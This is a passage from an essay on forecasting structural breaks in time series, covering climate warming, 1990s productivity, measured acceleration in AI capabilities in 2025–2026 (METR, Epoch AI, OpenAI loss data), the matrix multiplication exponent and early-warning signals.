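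Global averages may also hide changes that have begun in some regions. Bugajski, Pedersen and Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming*, divided the Earth's surface into 2,592 cells and estimated the probability that warming was accelerating in each. The probability exceeded 90 percent in 13.6 percent of cells with data for 1970 to 1990, and in 39.7 percent with data to the present. About 10 percent of cells could pass that mark by chance, so the first figure is weak evidence of acceleration. The second is well above 10 percent, although neighbouring cells are not independent.

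Satellite and ocean measurements, which fluctuate less from year to year, also showed the Earth's heating rate rising, according to an expert's comment published by the Science Media Centre in 2024. Cleaner air is a plausible cause, because it contains fewer of the particles that reflect sunlight. Together, the measurements and this possible cause make a rise in the warming rate likely, but its size remains uncertain. However, Robert Lund, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, remained less sure that warming had accelerated, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

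### American productivity in the 1990s

Economists faced the same delay with the rise in American productivity growth after 1995, which most of them now accept. Output per hour in American business grew about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, then nearly twice as fast for about a decade.

Official forecasts took several years to reflect the change. In early 1997 the Congressional Budget Office expected the economy to grow a little over 2 percent a year in the long run. By January 2001 it expected about 3 percent, largely because it had raised its forecast for productivity. Some people noticed sooner by looking at other evidence. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, argued that the official productivity figures were probably too low, because companies' profits were rising while prices stayed fairly stable.

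The government repeatedly revised its productivity data. In October 1999 it began to count business software as investment, which raised measured growth for the 1990s. Later revisions lowered growth estimates. In August 2001, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of productivity growth in 2000 from 4.3 to 3.0 percent. A forecaster testing in 1998 for a break therefore had different figures from those in today's databases, and a test on today's figures makes the change look easier to spot than it was.

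Even with perfect data, it would have taken years to detect a rise in productivity growth after 1995. Between 1973 and 1995, yearly growth typically differed from its average by about 1.5 percentage points. If the average then rose from 1.5 to 2.8 percent, a test that assumed the correct date for the change would have needed about seven years of data, through the end of 2002, for an even chance of detecting it. A test that also had to find the date would have needed about 26 years, far longer than the fast growth lasted.

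Larger changes in particular industries were easier to find. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen 2001) applied the new break tests to durable goods manufacturing, which includes computers, and found a break in the mid-1990s.

### The productivity claim of 2025 and 2026

Erik Brynjolfsson attributes the fast growth of American productivity in 2025 to AI. He estimates that productivity grew 1.3 percentage points faster than its earlier average, the same increase as in the calculation for the 1990s.

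One year at that rate is very little evidence of a break. If yearly growth varies as much as it did before 1995, about one year in five will be at least 1.3 points above average by chance. A test that took 2025 as the known date of the change would need about seven years of such growth, until around the end of 2031, to have an even chance of detecting it. The Stanford tracker's neutral rating for productivity growth is also weak evidence against his claim, because a real rise of this size would probably not be detectable yet.

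Forecasters who want an answer before 2031 will have to look at other data, as Greenspan did. For example, if AI is the cause, productivity should have risen most in the industries and firms that use it most.

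## The dispute over acceleration in AI, 2025 to 2026

Productivity figures may not settle the question before 2031, but researchers test new AI systems every few weeks. Since early 2025 they have used the results to argue about whether AI itself is improving faster. Much of the argument has centred on one chart from METR.

### METR's time horizon

The chart first appeared in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It plots each leading AI system's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method:

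1. METR times skilled engineers on each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 percent of the tasks in the current set, it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure.
2. The AI system attempts each task several times without help, and a program marks the results.
3. METR fits a curve for the system's chance of success, p, on a task that takes people t minutes: ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t.
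4. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50 percent, which is 2^(α/β).

For example, if β is 0.6 and the horizon is one hour, the system succeeds on 77 percent of 15-minute tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks. METR also calculates an 80 percent horizon, which in this example is 12 minutes.

In March 2025 the best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and the record had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Since the start of 2024 it had doubled every three and a half months, but that estimate rested on only about six record-setting systems. The evidence supported exponential growth but only weakly supported acceleration. Acceleration would still make a large difference to a long forecast. If the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, after five years it reaches tasks that take a person a little over two months. If it doubles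 every three and a half months, it reaches tasks that take about 70 years.

A second measure soon showed acceleration too. Using data up to November 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. It also found a 40 percent speed-up in METR's series from October 2024. According to a rule of thumb in Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. A steady yearly gain in points therefore corresponds to steady exponential growth in task length, and a rising yearly gain counts as acceleration.

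Both estimated breaks are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after one break and a month before the other.

### New tasks in January 2026

METR (2026) revised its estimates in January. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table shows how the doubling time changed, with 95 percent intervals where METR gave them.

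| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using old estimates for the earliest systems |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The faster pace since 2023 now looked more secure, because the whole interval for the doubling time lay below the long-run figure of 196 days. But the revision showed how much the measured pace depends on the choice of tasks. The estimated time horizon of the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Because the two systems were released 877 days apart, these estimates imply a doubling time of 188 days on the old tasks and 148 days on the new ones, although neither system had changed.

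METR had actual human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and those tasks matter most for the newest systems. In February it estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, twice the previous record, which was two months old. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

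That interval was too wide to show which of the competing trends was right. Opus 4.5, released about two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Opus 4.6 should have reached about 7 hours if the record was doubling every 196 days, or about 9 hours if it was doubling every 89 days, and both figures are well inside the interval. In February 2026 a forecaster could reasonably say that growth had been faster since 2023 than over the whole period since 2019, but not that it had sped up again that winter.

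### A sigmoid that had passed its inflection point

The same month, three University of Pennsylvania researchers argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) that the data fitted a slowdown just as well. They fitted a sigmoid, the same shape as a logistic curve, to METR's 15 record-setting systems, the last of which was GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this curve the yearly additions were already shrinking.

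The sigmoid was off by about 5 minutes on the typical horizon, and METR's exponential by about 18. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison gives the sigmoid an advantage, because they fitted it to the horizons in minutes, while METR had fitted the exponential to their logarithms. When errors are measured in minutes, a 10 percent miss on GPT-5.1 Codex Max adds about a thousand times as much to the squared error as a 10 percent miss on GPT-4. The sigmoid fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few systems, whose horizons had risen in nearly a straight line.

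The sigmoid put the ceiling too low, as early fits usually do, and later systems soon exceeded it. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which in this fit was 6 June 2025. The record-setting systems before and after that date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must have been roughly 200 minutes. On METR's new tasks, systems from that period had horizons 18 to 55 percent longer, which would raise the ceiling to about 4 to 5 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and the low end of its interval was 5 hours. By Naam's account, Claude Mythos Preview then reached 4 hours at 80 percent success, so its horizon at 50 percent must be longer, about 20 hours if β is 0.6.

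Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which ability is the product of two components, a base and a reasoning part, each following its own sigmoid. When one component levels off, rapid growth in the next can keep the total rising almost exponentially. In their fit, the base passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Without another breakthrough, progress would then level off.

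This version is much harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and METR's series ended in May. Other measures kept rising through October, which counts against a plateau. But a supporter could attribute the rise to a new breakthrough, so testing the model requires a way to identify breakthroughs in advance. Ge and colleagues also considered continued exponential growth plausible, and said their aim was to show how fragile such forecasts were. The version of their paper accepted for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 has a blunter title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the same aim. It also calls for better ways of evaluating forecasts.

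### Epoch AI's contest between eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took up the question with a proper forecasting test. It used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

A straight line on any of these scales stands for steady progress. The eight curves ranged from that line to a hyperbola:

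| Curve | What it implies about the pace |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a new constant pace, or both |
| Line with at most one break | Constant, or one change |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises, ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises steadily |
| Power law | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | Rises exponentially |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

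Epoch AI tested each curve out of sample, adding one reading at a time to the data used for fitting. For METR's series, the first fits used data up to January 2024. Epoch AI had chosen in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the fitted data. It also dropped single readings or blocks of readings to see whether a different curve would then rank first. It prepared the data in four ways, one of which stops a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

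Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, the curve with separate lines for reasoning models and other models performed best. Reasoning models had brought a one-time jump, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models gained 14 points a year and other models gained 6. By Naam's rule of thumb, 14 points a year means a doubling of the time horizon every 130 days, almost the same as METR's figure for the period since 2023.

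A single straight line best predicted scores on WeirdML, a test that gives a system only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not trained systems for those conditions. The test also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

Several steepening curves performed nearly as well as the separate lines, so Epoch AI could not determine how fast the pace was rising, or whether it was still rising. A six-month test is unlikely to settle either question. If one forecaster expects 14 points every year and another expects a pace that starts at 14 and rises by 3 each year, their forecasts differ by 0.4 points after six months. The 90 percent interval for a single score, that of OpenAI's o3, is about 3 points wide. After three years the forecasts differ by 13.5 points, almost a year's progress.

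None of the eight curves levels off, although the two with separate segments could have shown slower growth in the second segment. The comparison was therefore a better test of acceleration than of the plateau that Ge and colleagues proposed. The winning curve describes the change but could not have been used to predict it, because nobody could have fitted a line for reasoning models before any existed. By April there was good evidence that progress in programming and mathematics had sped up, but it was still unclear whether the pace had risen to a new constant level or would keep rising.

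### Between April and October

Some of the evidence that arrived over the following months was easy to misread. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the total revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Todd noticed that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. The total can therefore speed up even if neither company does, because the faster one becomes a larger part of it, as in Hanson's sum of exponentials. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold when Anthropic has a tenth of the revenue and 6.8-fold when it has half. The total can keep speeding up this way only until it approaches 10-fold growth.

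In July METR tested how well AI systems do research on their own. Volunteers had been competing since 2024 to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement cost about $2,500 of human work. It gave six AI systems up to $10,000 per run to look for improvements, and the best two achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. By METR's estimate, people would have achieved about 4 percent for the same money. METR considered its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and the volunteers had already found the easy improvements.

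These weak results are compatible with Kwa (2026), which inferred from Anthropic's code output that researchers' productivity had more than doubled, because a system that does poorly alone can still save a researcher a lot of time. The two findings suggest that if AI was speeding up research at the time, it did so mainly by helping human researchers.

In October Nguyen and Fithian re-examined METR's time horizon, whose formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They let the data determine the relationship and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

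The flat stretch probably didn't create the acceleration, even though leading systems crossed this range in 2023 and 2024. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, their results nearly matched METR's published estimates. So the published chart is a good record of ability on these tasks, even if its labels in minutes are misleading in places. The flat stretch is more of a problem for long extrapolations, because nobody knows whether tasks that take several weeks would continue the pattern or include another flat or steep stretch.

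### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until November 2026 nearly all the public evidence came from released systems. METR then published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data, after working with the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and interviewed about 15 staff members.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's main result, that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been gaining points on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 percent interval is 1.5 to 2.8, which is narrow enough to be convincing on its own terms. On a logarithmic scale the increase is about four standard errors, and about three would be enough even when the date of the change is chosen by searching the data.

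More broadly, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times, wider than the index's margin of error, because that margin leaves out some possible errors. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the earlier pace may also have been unusually low. If it was 30 percent below normal, the true speed-up would be 1.3-fold.

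Including the unreleased models affected both the size and the shape of the change in pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. A system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that Anthropic publishes with a new model, had given a 1.7-fold speed-up without the newest of these data. thezvi notes that from released models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. With the internal models included, the faster pace continued after the jump, which outsiders could not see in their own data.

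METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training computation faster. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration at the time of the report to the use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain. If the pace had doubled and AI accounted for exactly 80 percent of the increase, everything else had raised the pace by 20 percent. For late 2025, though, METR thought that other causes had probably played a large role, so AI research assistance may have become the main cause of a speed-up that began for other reasons.

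The evidence for the 80 percent figure is hard to assess from outside. In quick polls, staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's own February risk report for concluding too much from a small staff survey. In the public version of the assessment, Anthropic also removed most of what METR found most informative. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

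Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. Both the company and its reviewer therefore support the claim that development accelerated, but the account of how much each cause contributed rests largely on METR's word.

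One company's pace can also differ from the whole field's. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training computation, because labs also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

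### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November OpenAI published a measure that does not depend on a set of tasks. It is a language model's loss on OpenAI's internal code, which the company had kept out of training. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss, which OpenAI also calls log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

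GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of 0.91 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Almost three years after GPT-4, GPT-5.2's loss was hardly lower, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. During 2026 the loss fell to about 0.76, and lower in the latest models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

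A faster fall is surprising, because standard scaling laws predict a slower one. They have the form

loss = F + A·C^(−a),

where C is the computing power used in training, F is a floor that no model can get below, and A and a are constants. If C grows exponentially, the distance to the floor shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the yearly fall in the loss gets smaller. Nobody knows where the floor is. But the closer it is, the more remarkable the recent fall becomes, since each step then removes a larger share of what remains.

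The sevenfold figure still depends heavily on the flat years before 2026. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5. Tracking only the best loss to date would place part of the improvement in 2025 and reduce the contrast with 2026.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies trends in AI, worried that the shape of the graph might be a measurement artefact. One possible source is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new method used 5 percent fewer tokens for the same code, the loss of a model that predicted the code as well as before would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. Without a correction, this rise would hide progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration. The change in tokens could not explain a fall in loss among models that all use the new method.

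Thezvi doubts that the pattern is an artefact but concedes that it could be, partly because OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of code. Microsoft has since provided a partial check. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same code with the same tokens, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, so a second company's model has also moved well beyond GPT-4 on this measure. But a single score doesn't show when Microsoft's progress sped up.

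OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. It also says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI's account differs from METR's conclusion about Anthropic, but the two claims concern different companies, and OpenAI's covers only pretraining, while Anthropic's index reflects all of training.

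### Naam's evidence from the workplace

Naam accepts that benchmark scores are rising but denies that they reflect real work. His evidence comes from data OpenAI and Google published on how often their AI systems succeeded at internal company tasks of different lengths. He calculates that the time horizon at 80 percent success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

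Part of the gap comes from how METR defines task length. It times people who are skilled but new to the problem, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Messy instructions, unclear goals and the other difficulties of real work would then account for the remaining three- or fourfold gap.

A gap of constant size is not evidence for or against acceleration, because it only shifts the line down on a logarithmic chart. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or a delay of 15 to 22 months at METR's recent doubling times. Naam makes this point himself and relies more on a second finding. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's chart. If that continued, workplace ability would follow a slower trend than METR's, and the delay would grow.

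Four months of data from one company is a short record for such a conclusion. The mix of tasks may also have changed. People tend to give an AI system harder work as they come to trust it, so its success rate on tasks of a given length can stay level even as the system improves. A company could check for this by giving old and new systems the same random sample of real tasks. Naam's data are still the most direct evidence on whether faster progress on benchmarks has reached everyday research, and they suggest that much of it had not in 2026.

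### Reinforcement learning, feedback or the choice of tasks

These records suggest two speed-ups, probably with different causes. The first came in 2024, when time horizons and index scores began to rise faster while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed, so the gain must have come mostly from later stages of training. The obvious candidate is reinforcement learning, which labs used to build reasoning models. In this method, a system attempts problems and learns from its correct answers.

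The gain from scaling up reinforcement learning may happen only once. If reinforcement learning starts with 1 percent of the training budget and grows tenfold a year, it takes up the whole budget within two years. After that it can grow no faster than the budget itself. On this view the trend should eventually return to its old pace. It had not done so by late 2026, but forecasters can't infer a date for the return from this argument, since labs may also learn to use reinforcement learning more efficiently.

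The second speed-up began in late 2025 at Anthropic and in early 2026 in OpenAI's pretraining. Reinforcement learning cannot explain the fall in pretraining loss. Feedback from AI to research may explain part of both changes, and METR's estimate is the best available for Anthropic because METR had access to internal data. But the weak results of AI systems working alone in July, OpenAI's own account and the likely role of other causes in late 2025 are all reasons not to treat the 80 percent as settled.

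These speed-ups may be less general than they appear, because METR's tasks, Anthropic's index and three of Epoch AI's measures all favour work that a program can mark, which is also the work that reinforcement learning improves most easily. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be. This objection doesn't apply to the pretraining loss, which isn't marked as right or wrong, but OpenAI reported it only for computer code. There is still no evidence of a similar acceleration in tasks without clear answers.

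The next year of data could help separate these explanations. If Anthropic's earlier pace was near Epoch AI's 14 points a year, its recent pace is about 27. Feedback strong enough to sustain an acceleration should push the gain well above 27 points in the year to October 2027, even if spending and staff grow no faster than before. A gain near 27 would fit a new constant pace, and a gain near 14 would mean the speed-up had been temporary.

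## Changes that the series itself did not announce

Forecasters who argued about AI in 2026 at least had scores that were already rising faster. Other changes don't show up in a series until they happen. One mathematical record barely changed for decades, then fell sharply in a single day.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

The schoolbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices, which are grids of numbers, takes about n³ operations. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), the mathematician Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices requires eight multiplications of numbers, and found a way to do it with seven. Splitting a large matrix into four blocks, each block into four more, and so on repeats the saving at every scale, which reduces the total to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach. It cannot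 be below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers, and the usual conjecture was that it equals 2.

The table shows the best proved upper bound at various dates. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists most of the figures.

| Date | Best proved bound | Fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | |
| 1979 | 2.7799 | 0.027 |
| 1981 | 2.522 | 0.258 |
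| 1990 | 2.3755 | 0.147 |
| 2010 | 2.3737 | 0.0018 |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | 0.0024 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.0002 |
| 6 October 2026 | 2.25 | 0.121 |

In mid-August 2026 METR surveyed public records of discoveries and saw no acceleration in the one for the matrix multiplication exponent. A few days later Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the upper bound by 0.00016 with help from an AI system that improves programs. On 6 October Zadeh lowered it by another 0.00002. The same day, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, soon gave a simpler proof that covers more kinds of numbers. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent is also at least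 9/4, so it is now known to be exactly 9/4.

For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, progress from 2010 to 2024 cut the number of operations by about 2 percent. OpenAI's proof cut the remaining operations by two thirds. Nobody had yet found a case where the new method was faster in practice, according to a comment reproduced in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

### What the flat record justified

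Someone who extended the pace of 2010 to 2024 would have forecast a bound of 2.3710 for the end of 2026. Without OpenAI's proof, that forecast would have been almost exactly right, since Zadeh's bound was 2.3712.

The record also justified a low but not negligible probability of a large fall. Before October, two improvements had each lowered the bound by at least 0.1, in 1981 and 1990. Adding the usual extra half to those two events and dividing by the 57 years since Strassen's discovery gives a rate of 4.4 percent a year, or a 20 percent chance within five years. A forecaster who counted only the 36 years since 1990 would have got 7 percent. But someone who looked only at the small steps since 2010 would have thought a large fall almost impossible, because by AI Impacts' measure it equalled about 700 years of progress at that pace.

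The record was flat because the method behind it had a known limit. Dupont and colleagues note that every improvement in the past 40 years relied on the laser method, and the web page *Matrix Multiplication* noted in August that even broad generalisations of this method cannot get below about 2.3078. A forecaster could therefore correctly conclude that the laser method would never reach 2.25, but could not rule out that another method would. OpenAI's proof started from the multiplication of polynomials instead.

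In October, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proved that the new method also had a limit, because its ingredients could not give a bound below 9/4. The November proof showed that no method can go below 9/4, since a lower exponent would allow circuits to check lists for repeated entries in fewer steps than the task is known to need. Forecasters who expected the bound to fall slowly towards 2 were also wrong. According to Kasanmascheff in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the value than by the fact that anyone could prove the exponent to be above 2.

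### METR's survey of discoveries

METR surveyed three kinds of discovery to see whether their pace changed around January 2026. Reports of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might exploit, had accelerated sharply. The last column of the table scales the 2026 count to a full year.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Share of 2026 reports crediting AI | Yearly pace against 2025 |
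|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 42% | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 46% | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 11% | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 1.3% | 2.5 times |

A rise in reported vulnerabilities need not mean an equal rise in danger. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks rose 10 percent from the previous six months, while the number reported rose 45 percent. But attacks often come months or years after a report, so the gap may close. The faster pace of reporting may not last, because old code contains a limited number of flaws and searchers can run out of new ones to find.

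The evidence in mathematics was weaker. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but METR did not count papers as discoveries. It preferred lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up beforehand. One such list, by Ben Green, has about 100 problems, and mathematicians solved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025. METR counted three more full or partial solutions in the first seven and a half months of 2026, two of them with AI. At the earlier pace, the chance of at least three solutions in that time would have been about 11 percent.

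The survey found no clear acceleration in seven measures of optimisation, which included a chess engine, file compression and the matrix exponent. Some of these could hardly have shown one so soon. The makers of one program for solving planning problems release a new version only once a year, and nobody had set a compression record since October 2023. The bound on the matrix exponent had improved six times in 14 years, so at an unchanged pace the chance of no improvement between January and mid-August was 77 percent. If the pace had tripled, the chance would still have been 45 percent. METR's result was therefore accurate but was weak evidence about whether the pace had changed.

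### Using one series to forecast another

METR suggests four reasons for the unevenness. People may have spent more on AI in some fields, AI may be better at some kinds of problem, companies may keep some discoveries secret, and some fields may have better records. If a field still looks slow because little has been spent on it, it could speed up as soon as somebody pays for an attempt. If AI is bad at that kind of problem, more money may not help. If the cause is secrecy or poor records, the field may have sped up already.

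OpenAI's October results partly fit the spending explanation. thezvi reports that OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 open problems and used roughly three hours' worth of computing for each solution. But the model was new, so its greater ability may have mattered more than the number of attempts.

How much a speed-up in one series raises the odds of a speed-up in another depends on how much more likely the first is when the second is about to follow than when it isn't. Suppose a forecaster gives optimisation a 10 percent chance of speeding up soon, and thinks vulnerability research would already have sped up in 90 percent of the cases where optimisation is about to follow and in 60 percent of the cases where it isn't. The sharp rise in vulnerabilities then multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability only to 14 percent.

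The choice of comparison series matters a good deal. METR grouped the matrix exponent with chess engines and planning software, but the exponent's record improves only when someone proves a theorem, so mathematics was a closer comparison, and evidence from it was already available. At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results whose arguments the company's model had generated. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding them took about $2,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's prices.

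A forecaster who knew this had good reason to expect more breakthroughs in mathematics, but couldn't tell which problems would be solved. The 4,000 attempts in October produced 372 families of results, or about one for every eleven problems. Even someone who knew of the attempts and this success rate would have given a result on the matrix exponent only about a 9 percent chance, unless they had reason to think it was easier than the other problems.

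Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that outside researchers later noticed a second result in the November paper, a proof that the number of steps a circuit needs to check a list for repeats grows faster than the list. Researchers had tried to prove this since the 1970s. The computer scientist Or Zamir thought the result might raise the chance of someone settling P versus NP from 1 percent to perhaps 5, which multiplies the odds by about five. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable. Zamir's inference is much stronger than the one from vulnerabilities to optimisation, because the new result removes an obstacle to settling P versus NP.

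### Castle, Fawcett and Hendry's conditions for forecasting a break

Jennifer Castle, Nicholas Fawcett and David Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting Breaks and Forecasting During Breaks*, set out what a forecaster needs in order to predict a break accurately:

1. The break is predictable at all.
2. Information relevant to it exists.
3. The forecaster has that information when making the forecast.
4. The forecaster's model has a form that can use the information.
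5. The forecaster can choose that model before the break.
6. The forecaster can also estimate it before the break.

They separate the "normal forces" that drive a series from the "break drivers" that change its course. Past values of a series mostly reflect normal forces, so information about break drivers usually has to come from other sources. The past can help with the last two conditions only if a similar break has happened before.

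The fall in DNA sequencing costs after 2007 met the first three conditions, because companies had been selling the new machines for two years. A forecaster could have built a model from the machines' prices and output, but estimating it would have been harder because nobody knew how quickly later versions would improve. The third condition failed for nearly everyone in the case of the matrix exponent, because the most useful information was inside OpenAI. The fourth probably failed even for OpenAI, since nobody had a model that turned a system's general ability into a probability that it would prove a particular theorem.

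Castle, Fawcett and Hendry expected that most attempts to forecast breaks would fail, so they also recommended methods that recover quickly after a break. One such method restarts each forecast from the latest reading instead of pulling it back towards a long-run average. This would have missed the fall in October but not repeated the error in November. However, a forecaster who restarts after every reading will also follow noise.

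### Rising variance and slower recovery

Some researchers look at the fluctuations of a series for signs of an approaching shift, even while its average seems steady. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2009) reviewed the idea in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, with examples from lakes, the climate and financial markets. The idea applies to systems that return to balance after a disturbance, like a ball in a valley. As the valley gets shallower, the ball rolls back more slowly after each push, until the valley disappears and the ball rolls away.

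In a simple model, x is the distance from the balance point and a fraction a of it remains after each period:

x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + shock.

If the shocks have variance s², the variance of x is s²/(1 − a²). As a approaches 1, old shocks fade more slowly and the variance of x grows without limit.

| Fraction remaining, a | Periods to recover halfway | Variance of x, if s² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
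| 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

Larger shocks would also raise the variance, but they wouldn't make successive readings more alike, so researchers look for a rise in both the variance and the correlation between successive readings.

In *Warning of a Forthcoming Collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023) used these signals to forecast when the circulation would collapse. It carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Continuous direct measurements began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in, and found that variance and correlation had risen. They estimated a collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 percent range of 2025 to 2095, assuming that the circulation had been moving steadily towards a tipping point since about 1924.

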